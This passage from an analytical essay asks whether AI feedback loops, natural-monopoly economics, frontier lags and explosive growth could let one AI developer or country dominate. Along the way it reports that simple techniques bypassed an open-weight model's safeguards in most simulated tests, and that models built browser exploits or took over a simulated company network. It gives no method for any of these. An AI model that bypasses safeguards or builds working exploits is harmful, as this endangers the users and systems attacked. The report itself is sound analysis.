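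Even a loop that hits a ceiling could greatly affect the balance of power. If research runs at five times the old pace, a six-month lead equals two and a half years of software progress at the old pace. That is far less than Kokotajlo's thirty years, but it is a long time in AI, considering how far the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose in thirteen months. Without a ceiling, the same six-month lead could equal almost any amount of progress.

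### OpenAI's pretraining figures

In November, Pachocki (2026) released a second set of figures, OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

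In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This is what one would expect if AI had begun to speed up AI research.

We would also expect this if OpenAI had fixed an old problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous writer gw argues that the company had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then put two years of ordinary human research into one model in about March 2026, which is when the line bends.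 Larger training runs on spare compute could explain the models after that. On this account, some of the sevenfold figure reflects catching up, and it would be a mistake to expect the new slope to last.

Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that even when loss stayed the same, the capability of open-weight models rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. Broader capability indices also don't show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tentatively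 attributes this mismatch to differences in how well models use longer outputs.

None of this measures a lead, because it doesn't compare OpenAI with anyone else. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls, but losses from different companies are hard to compare because their models split text into different units and train on different data. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. If every leading developer is speeding up, Kokotajlo's correction applies, and their leads, now months long, could shrink even as each month of lead matters more.

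The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, allows a comparison between companies. In a late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running comment thread, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI took the lead after its rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and that Anthropic overtook it after its own rate roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and nostalgebraist suspects both speedups came from the large-scale use of reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, Anthropic overtook OpenAI despite getting the same speedup about a year later, and a feedback loop had little to do with it. METR thinks AI automation is the main reason Anthropic is still progressing at the faster rate, but the public version of its report omits the reasons for this view, so outsiders can't yet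 tell which explanation is right.

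## Why the market for AI might have few winners

Ordinary economics could let a developer leave its rivals behind, even without a feedback loop in its research, if AI is a winner-take-all market, in which a small edge in quality, cost or timing brings most of the sales. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) makes the standard case for this. Foundation models are large models, like the ones behind ChatGPT, that people can adapt to many uses. The paper concludes that the most capable ones tend towards natural monopoly, and that their market might eventually be the entire economy.

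### Train once, sell many times

A market is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply everything customers want at a lower total cost than two or more firms could. If C(q) is the cost of producing q units, then for any way of dividing the output between two firms,

C(q₁ + q₂) < C(q₁) + C(q₂)

and the same holds for three firms or more. The definition is only about costs, so several firms can compete in a natural monopoly, at least for a while.

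Frontier models fit this definition because they are expensive to train and cheap to run. Suppose training costs $10 billion and each unit of AI work costs $1 to serve. A firm that sells 10 billion units has an average cost of $2. A firm that sells 2 billion has an average cost of $6, because it spreads the same training cost over a fifth of the sales. Together they spend $32 billion, while one firm could serve all their customers for $22 billion because it would train only one model. Vipra and Korinek note that a single producer would avoid this duplication but would also gain a lot of market power.

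At a price of $3, the larger firm makes $10 billion and the smaller one loses $6 billion. At a margin of $2 per unit, the smaller firm would have to sell 5 billion units to break even. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a paper on self-fulfilling automation, gives the general condition that a supplier trains a model only if its margin per unit times the usage it expects over the model's life covers the training cost.

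Economies of scope strengthen the effect. One model can plan a holiday and check computer code, so its developer can recover the cost of training it from many industries. A rival that trains its own model for one industry has to recover the whole cost there. The rival can instead fine-tune somebody else's model, which costs far less than training one from scratch, but then it depends on a supplier.

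### Data, habit and rising costs

Users' conversations can become training data, so the most popular model might improve fastest and become more popular still. In a revised version of *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) accept that this loop exists but doubt that user data is the main source of better models. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if extra data soon becomes much less useful. In that case, a million new conversations would improve the follower's model much more than the leader's.

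Gans, in *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, separates the market for training data from the market for the data that customers enter to get an answer. A hospital has its own treatment records and a manufacturer its own production records, and neither has to hand them over to use a model well. So having the best model doesn't give a developer everything it needs to replace its customers. Training data is a bigger problem for newcomers. Google and Meta can use data from their own platforms, and Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. A company starting today may have to pay for text that the first developers took for free.

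People tend to stay with the AI service they know, which also helps the market leader. A flat monthly subscription discourages them from paying for a second service, and Google and Microsoft have built their AI into office software that people already use. Businesses that connect to a model through a programming interface can switch more easily, especially if competing models use the same standard.

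The cost of entry has risen quickly. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that training a frontier model cost about $100 million and that he expected the cost to reach $5–10 billion by 2025 or 2026. Costs rise partly because a developer that outspends the others can take their customers, so the others have to spend more too.

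Suppose customers pay all developers combined $30 billion more than it costs to serve them. That can support three developers if each must spend $10 billion on training, but only one if training costs $30 billion. Korinek and Vipra think rising training costs increasingly push the market towards monopoly. But they also expect the market to grow, and they can't tell whether revenue or training costs will rise faster. A bigger market supports more developers only if they don't respond to the potential extra revenue by spending more on each model.

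### What wears the advantage away

When Vipra and Korinek first circulated their analysis in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, which ranks models by which of two answers users prefer. The top model had only about a 55% chance of beating the second in a comparison. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra now described competition as fierce, although beating a model from early 2023 was easier than matching the newest one.

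Models also go out of date quickly. OpenAI updated GPT-4 seven times in less than 20 months. In the example, suppose the larger firm expected to sell its 10 billion units over two years. If a better model replaces its own after six months, it sells only 2.5 billion, and its average cost rises from $2 to $5. It then has to pay for another training run and win its customers again. Each generation therefore gives challengers a new chance, but only those with a lot of money can take it. In the same six months, the smaller firm would sell half a billion units at an average cost of $21.

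Price wars hurt large firms as well as small ones. Once both firms have trained their models, they can't get the $10 billion back, and either gains from any sale above $1. If customers think the two products are equally good, the firms will undercut each other until the price is close to $1, which economists call Bertrand competition. At that price, neither firm recovers any of its training cost. Korinek and Vipra thought the 2024 market was close to this point.

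*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) measures how far AI prices have fallen. In June 2020 OpenAI charged $60 for GPT-3 to read a million tokens, which are short pieces of text. By early 2026 a model at least as good cost $0.10. The paper finds a break in the price trend in May 2024 and treats it as the start of a shift from price cuts driven by technology to faster cuts driven by competition. The launch of OpenAI's cheap GPT-4o-mini and a price war involving the Chinese developer DeepSeek helped drive this shift. Flagship models are an exception. They carry an average premium of 31.5 times for reasoning, so customers evidently don't regard the best models as interchangeable with the cheap ones.

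Low prices now don't guarantee competition later, because if margins stay near zero, no developer can pay for the next training run. Korinek and Vipra compare AI to the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where years of heavy losses ended with a few survivors earning monopoly profits. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), in the Minnesota Law Review, treats market power as less of a problem. It describes the industry as highly innovative despite having few firms, and suggests that some monopoly profit may be needed to pay for innovation. That is a reason to tolerate a few large developers, but it does little to address concerns about how much power they would have.

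Customers can also use several suppliers, sending routine work to a cheap model and difficult work to an expensive one. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) presents a scenario in which frontier models become a luxury product, while open-weight models that cost about a thousandth as much to develop do most of the routine work. Vipra and Korinek expected a similar market in 2023, with few firms at the frontier and intense competition behind it. Even if many suppliers were profitable, one or two companies could still have the only models that matter for weapons research or hacking.

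The leader may not have enough chips to serve everyone. If it can supply only 4 billion of the 12 billion units in the example, its average cost is $3.50. Even a rival with a slightly worse model would have an average cost of only $2.25 if it served the other 8 billion. The *Memory Scarcity* scenario assumes chips will stay expensive, with the cost of computation improving by only 10% to 25% each year while developers increase their training compute 2.5-fold each year.

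Chip makers can also take the profits when chips are scarce. If they raise the cost of serving a unit from $1 to $2, the larger firm's $10 billion profit at a price of $3 disappears. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. In the blog post *The most important conversation in economics we risk getting wrong*, Aussienomics expects the bottleneck to keep moving, perhaps to energy or data centres, so that no firm can capture everything. This makes a dominant AI developer less likely, but whoever controls the bottleneck also has considerable power while it lasts.

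### Returns for one firm and returns for everyone

The two sides of the dispute often mean different things by "increasing returns to scale." Textbook slides from Pearson (2009) distinguish internal economies of scale, where a firm's costs depend on its own size, from external ones, where they depend on the size of the industry. Growth economists apply the second idea to the whole economy. Internal returns enrich the firm that grows, while external returns reach everyone, for example when a larger economy produces more inventions that other firms can use.

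A small model shows why this matters. Let a firm have capital k, including its chips and AI workers, and let the whole economy have capital K. Its output y could follow either of these rules:

- external returns: y = k × K^0.5
- internal returns: y = k^1.5

If every firm doubles its capital, total output rises about 2.8-fold under both external and internal returns. Now suppose only one of a thousand equal firms doubles its capital. Under external returns, its output roughly doubles, and every other firm's output rises by about 0.05%. Under internal returns, its output rises 2.8-fold and the others gain nothing. We therefore can't tell from the economy's growth rate whether one firm is outgrowing the others.

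The models that predict explosive growth need only external increasing returns. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that a larger economy does more research, which raises productivity everywhere, so doubling all the inputs more than doubles output. Human labour normally limits this process because people can't multiply as fast as factories. If AI can replace labour, every important input can grow along with the economy, and growth accelerates. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely, explosive growth is science fiction* quotes the economist Charles Jones, who attributes these returns to ideas being non-rival, meaning that one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for others. But the article doubts that such models remain reliable so far outside the conditions they were designed for.

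Romer's *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth* (1986) showed that growth can speed up over time without a monopoly, in an essentially competitive economy. Many firms can use the same idea at once, but its owner may keep it secret. Whether the increasing returns from AI stay within the firms that develop it or spread to others depends partly on how well those firms can guard their ideas.

One source of returns does seem to be internal. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* starts from the fact that a developer with more chips can run more copies of its model and also train a better one. If T is training compute and I is the compute for running the model, output is proportional to

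I × T^c

where c measures how well training can substitute for running. Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Doubling both kinds of compute then quadruples output. By the same formula, ten equal developers who each trained their own model would together produce only a tenth of what they could produce by pooling their chips.

That is a very strong push towards a single developer. It is awkward for Ege Erdil, who made the same point about returns on Patel's podcast, though he expects AI's effects to be spread widely. But the formula probably exaggerates the effect. Training and running can substitute for each other only within limits, often a few factors of ten, and beyond some point more training stops helping with a given task. A developer that quadruples its output may also have to cut its prices to sell it, so its revenue may not quadruple. And if developers learn from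 one another, their separate training runs are less wasteful than the formula implies.

### Whether AI removes the limits on firm size

The argument so far has concerned companies that sell AI, but AI might also let the companies that use it grow much larger. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because arranging everything through the market is costly, and that they grow larger when it becomes cheaper to organise work internally. Large firms today waste a lot of effort because their leaders see only filtered reports and their employees have interests of their own.

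In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies could review every change to the company's code and answer every customer, then pass what they learned to a central "mega-Sundar". A firm could also copy its most successful team a thousand times. Patel supposes that the copies would all share the company's goals, which would remove the usual conflict between employees and their employer. He was only 25% sure that such firms will work roughly this way.

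If a firm could copy any worker it needed, it might have little reason to buy from other firms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, give a more formal version of this argument. Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, who might run the cafés in a chain. Headquarters can coordinate the cafés if it owns them, which multiplies the value of each manager's effort by λ. But a manager who owns her café works harder, because she can still earn money from it if she falls out with headquarters. The share of her effort's value that she could obtain alone is α. With two managers, central ownership is definitely better if

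λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager could get a third of the value by herself, central ownership is sure to win once coordination more than doubles that value.

This result assumes that headquarters can run a café without relying on what the manager knows. If that knowledge exists only in her head, the model implies that she should own the café. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present this as a version of Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument against central planning. Hayek thought that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people and no planner could collect it all.

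AI could change this by turning local know-how into data and by helping headquarters process more of it. Suppose there are N cafés and headquarters can coordinate only M of them. The condition becomes

λ > (N/M) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With a hundred cafés and α still at one third, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by 13.4 if headquarters can handle ten cafés, but by only 1.34 if it can handle all hundred.

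Retailing offers some early evidence. In the 1980s the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used software to tell its shops when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. These changes happened mostly before modern AI, and better computing was surely only one of the causes. Four retailers with 40% of sales is also much less concentrated than one firm running the economy.

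The usual Hayekian reply is that some knowledge can't be turned into data. *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, a column by the economist Daron Acemoglu in the Khaleej Times, quotes Hayek on knowledge that "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", so even a very powerful language model would not have it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig answer that sales data already give Walmart's headquarters much of what only a shopkeeper used to know. They accept that people on the spot may keep an advantage in rare situations, and that even an all-AI economy would need local decisions where signals travel too slowly, but they expect such cases to become a smaller part of the economy.

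A better Hayekian argument, which Patel borrows from the writer Gwern Branwen, is that even a brilliant planner needs some way to find out that a plan is wrong. A company can tell from its profits and losses whether its plans work, and one that grows too large may drift away from what customers want. So Patel doesn't think it inevitable that one "gigafirm" would absorb the economy. A firm that bought all its competitors could no longer learn from seeing one of them do the job better.

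Tamay Besiroglu added on the podcast that AI would make planners more capable but would also make the economy more complicated. Patel illustrated this by saying that Apple could perhaps have planned the economy of the ancient city of Uruk but couldn't plan today's world economy. Erdil guessed that central planning would still not be the best system, though he didn't think anyone had worked through the question in much detail.

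AI can also move knowledge from headquarters to local businesses. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that a café chain's headquarters has its own expertise, for example in marketing and supply. If AI gives a café owner the same expertise, she may no longer need the chain. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well on an innovation task as teams without it. His argument depends on wide access to AI, which he thinks is more likely if several developers keep competing. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig agree that knowledge could flow both ways, but they expect headquarters to win where the local businesses depend heavily on one another.

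AI could make firms smaller at first and larger later. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024), basic AI leads to smaller firms and advanced AI to larger ones. A rise in tiny companies using AI would therefore be weak evidence that firms will stay small.

Larger firms wouldn't necessarily belong to an AI developer. Patel expects a company's private knowledge to become its main protection once anyone can copy skilled workers. General Motors could get engineers as good as Tesla's, but it still wouldn't have Tesla's driving data. He worries more about shareholders, who would know almost nothing about the business compared with the AI running it. They could lose effective control of the company even if no competitor took it over.

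## How far rivals lag behind the leading developers

A large training budget protects a developer only while its rivals can't match the resulting model. Researchers usually measure the frontier lag by finding when the leader first matched a follower's score on a set of tests. By this method, the three leading American developers were only weeks apart in November 2026. The best open-weight models were about three months behind overall, and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

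### Weeks apart at the top

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 9 November. The previous best was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart and colleagues. By 17 November, about a week after the record, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, says these two models top the index.

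Google had gone more than seven months without releasing a closed model above its small "Flash" class. Then, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon tied with GPT-6 Astra on the testing company's Intelligence Index on 30 September, scoring 23 points more than Google's previous large model. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Neon third on 18 November, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. Neon scored one point more than Carbon, the leading model three weeks earlier, so Google was at most three weeks behind.

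Which model leads also depends on the test. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra had set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but judged it bad at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

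These leads are small, but they aren't just noise. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1, which scored only three points lower. The leads don't last, though. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average since late 2025, compared with every 213 days from 2022 to 2024.

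### Months behind with open weights

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares an open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. It uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on one scale. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 was at 368 by then.

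The lag depends a lot on when it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, although neither model had changed. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model.

Other researchers have used different tests:

- Epoch AI uses its general index.
- In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute uses its own hacking tests.
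- Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each "era", such as the first reasoning model or the first reliable agent.

| Measure | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index (Epoch AI) | 3 months (October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| Hacking tests (AISI) | 6–10 months (most of 2025) | 4–7 months (mid-2026) |
| First model of an era (Cloutier and colleagues) | 8.5 months (reasoning) | 4.8–6 months (agents) |
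| Lag on release day (Raschka) | 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) | 95 days (Kimi K3), 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 175 days (Ergo) |

There's no clear trend in these figures. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, but they have only three eras, and by the time an open model matches the first closed model of an era, the leaders have better ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete and finds that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates continued, open models would be ahead within a year, but it is risky to extrapolate from such short trends.

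The true lag is probably longer than the popular tests suggest, because developers can train their models for tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable 5 for their own work, even though Kimi K3 outscored it on the tests they chose. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in an October round of Epoch AI's trial of models on its own office work, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, which the best closed models did fairly well.

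Cybersecurity shows how much the lag in one skill can differ from the average. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model. It scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October, between GPT-5.4, a closed model from March that scored 157, and GPT-5.5, an April model that scored 162. The leaders had reached 171 by then. Some of these scores come from only a few tests, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) got similar results for the previous model, GLM-5.2. It judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as a model released six months before it, and about as good at hacking as one released four months before it.

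### How followers catch up

Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company finishes some promising research, trains an impressive model and jumps ahead. The others then work out which advances mattered and reproduce them. Just knowing that something works helps followers a great deal, since they can skip many of the experiments that failed.

GLM-5.3 shows how little a follower may need to improve its model. Z.ai announced it two months after releasing GLM-5.2. According to SemiAnalysis, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of the improvement came from later stages of training. SiliconANGLE reports that Z.ai had AI agents build practice environments modelled on real software projects and write exercises for them. Another agent checked that the exercises were solvable before GLM-5.3 attempted them. The company built its training system on two open-source tools.

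Followers can also copy skills without learning the methods behind them. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to produce similar ones. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The suggestion remains unproven, and Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, didn't respond to a request for comment.

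People who change employers take their knowledge with them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* mentions both talent and distillation as ways for Chinese and open-model companies to compete. Nobody seems to have measured how much either contributes, so it is hard to predict what would happen if the leading developers blocked one of them.

Cheaper hardware also helps rivals catch up. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. The AI computing capacity added each quarter has also been doubling about every nine months, so more companies can afford a training run that only the leaders could pay for a year or two earlier.

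### China's shortage of chips

The strongest followers are mostly Chinese, and they have far less compute than American developers, partly because of American export controls. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye estimated the site's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and inferred which chips it holds from Huawei's chip sales.

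Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger has about 7% of that, or about an eighth at the top of its range. The gap is unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI projects that the Tennessee site will have 1,824,000 H100-equivalents in early 2027 and that Horinger will have 141,000 a year later.

Huawei can't make enough AI chips to meet demand in China. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia, based on the number of chips and the performance of each. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, should ease by 2028, but Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory should grow. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in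 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company has postponed selling its AI chips abroad.

Chinese companies have partly got around this by renting foreign computing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign computing power that China can use remotely at a million H100-equivalents in 2026, about twelve times Horinger's capacity, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. This access may not last. The commentator Parekh writes in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026) that in November the American government and AI companies moved to block smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all at once. He puts the resulting American lead at nine months, compared with three to six months before. That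 is one commentator's estimate, but December's measurements can't refute it, because Chinese companies trained the models measured before the restrictions could have had much effect.

Companies with little compute are only about three months behind, probably because copying an advance takes fewer experiments than discovering it. But even if two countries had equally good models, the one with ten times the chips could run about ten times as many instances. A country can therefore be only slightly behind in model quality but very far behind in how much work its AI can do.

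### Chinese models in American firms

Developers can win customers without fully catching up with the leaders. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

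Usage figures support the chairs' description. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was among the ten most-used models in June on OpenRouter, a service that offers more than 400. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts open models for other companies, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August. That was twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March.

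This deprives the leaders of revenue they need for their next training runs. A developer also can't withdraw weights that other people have already downloaded, so it can't cut those customers off. But Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed developers may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users.

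### From months to power

How much more the leader can do than its rivals depends on the pace of progress as well as the lag in months. Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the best score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years. At that rate, a follower three months behind trails by 3.5 points. If progress were ten times as fast and the follower were still three months behind, the gap would be 35 points, roughly the distance between Claude Fable 5.2 and o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025.

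The second calculation assumes that followers don't speed up. If they also moved ten times as fast, the lag would shrink to about nine days and the gap would stay at 3.5 points. AI could speed up distillation and the reproduction of other people's methods, since both are mostly computer work. Hiring, building data centres and spying would speed up less, and Kokotajlo expected leaks to stay close to human speed. So the gap would depend on which of these followers relied on most.

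Even today, a lag in time converts only roughly into a gap in ability. Epoch AI's figures for early 2026 show an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points, but if scores rose steadily by 14 points a year, a four-month lag would mean a gap of less than 5 points. Scores rise in jumps as companies release new models, so just after a big jump a follower can be close in time but far behind in ability.

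A gap of a few points on the general index can also mean a large difference on a particular task. Lee had put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, from the next generation, only four points apart. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Sol had never taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network, whereas Astra did so in every completed run. Astra's runs had no active defenders, however, and a setup error gave it extra starting access.

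Kimi K3 is a similar case. It was about three months behind on release by Raschka's measure, but it lagged further in hacking than that figure suggests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that American and British government testers found it did not achieve the most severe kind of break-in on any of 41 hacking tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on 20 of them on average.

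A developer can be dangerous without catching up to the leader. Epoch AI's researchers had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that hadn't yet reached users. The model built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. It was more than six months behind the best closed models at the time, but it only had to beat Firefox's defences. Such attacks make it harder for a leader to keep everyone else harmless, but they don't give followers a way to stop a leader whose own attacks are much better.

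### What the leaders hold privately

These measurements compare models that outsiders can test, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5, which they treat as the public version. If that is right, Amazon's Ergo, released 175 days after Fable 5, came out about 290 days after Anthropic had finished training a model of the same quality.

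But followers also hold models back. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, and Amazon presumably spent some time testing Ergo before releasing it. If everyone waits equally long, the lag between released models is about the same as the lag between the developers' best unreleased models. But the leaders may wait longer, either because their models are riskier or because they have more to gain from using them alone, and then the real lag would be longer than the releases suggest.

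Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is the best recent test of whether withholding a model stops rivals from matching it. In April the company gave the model only to trusted defenders of computer systems, because it could build sophisticated attacks by itself. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues had reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities and weak safeguards. Simple techniques bypassed those safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but CAISI also tested the model and found it the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

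So the restricted release gave defenders about five months. It wasn't a complete test of withholding a model, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in the same month and was nearly as good at hacking. Z.ai could have learned from GPT-5.5, and Anthropic had publicly announced what Mythos could do. A developer that kept its best model secret and used it only for its own research would give rivals no answers to train on and no hint of what to copy. It would also give up the revenue from selling access, and Christiano thought this loss would soon make it fall behind. Until then, the published estimate of the lag could stay at three months however far ahead the private model was.

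## Whether explosive growth widens an economic lead

A lead of a few months in AI would matter far more if it let a country gain an ever larger share of the world economy. In a 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson examined how a country might outgrow the rest of the world in this way. He left out war to focus on the economics, and his conclusions were tentative.

Fast growth alone doesn't widen a lead. The American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, and it will still be eight times as large in a century if both grow at the same rate, whether that is 3% or 30% a year. The ratio rises only if the larger economy grows faster. Davidson thinks full automation could cause this, because a country could then turn its output into more labour, and its growth would speed up as its economy got bigger.

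Most economists don't expect explosive growth. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, they expect a few percentage points of growth from AI at best, much as with earlier general-purpose technologies. If they are right, Davidson's argument doesn't apply, because it assumes explosive growth.

### A constant lead in years

Davidson illustrates accelerating growth with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

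where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the time in years and k is a constant. At any moment the country's growth rate is k times its current output, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. Suppose k is 0.01, and two countries that neither trade nor copy each other start with outputs of 2 and 1.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate |
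|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2% | 1% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 10% | 1.7% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 100% | 2% |

The equation predicts that the leader's output becomes infinite in year 50, so it can't hold forever. Actual growth would slow before then as the country ran into physical limits.

The follower is on the same path as the leader but fifty years behind. It reaches an output of 2, where the leader began, in year 50. The lead stays at fifty years, but the leader's economy grows more in each successive fifty-year period. Kokotajlo compared this situation to two identical cars joining a motorway a few seconds apart.

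Davidson also gives a more realistic example. If one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow at 3%, the larger is about 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, the leader's output doubles seven times in those 14 years. The leader is then 128 times as large as the follower and produces over 99% of their combined output. To get that far ahead, it has to keep up that pace for 14 years while the follower learns nothing from it. If output doubled every month, this would take seven months.

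### Trade and the need for a majority

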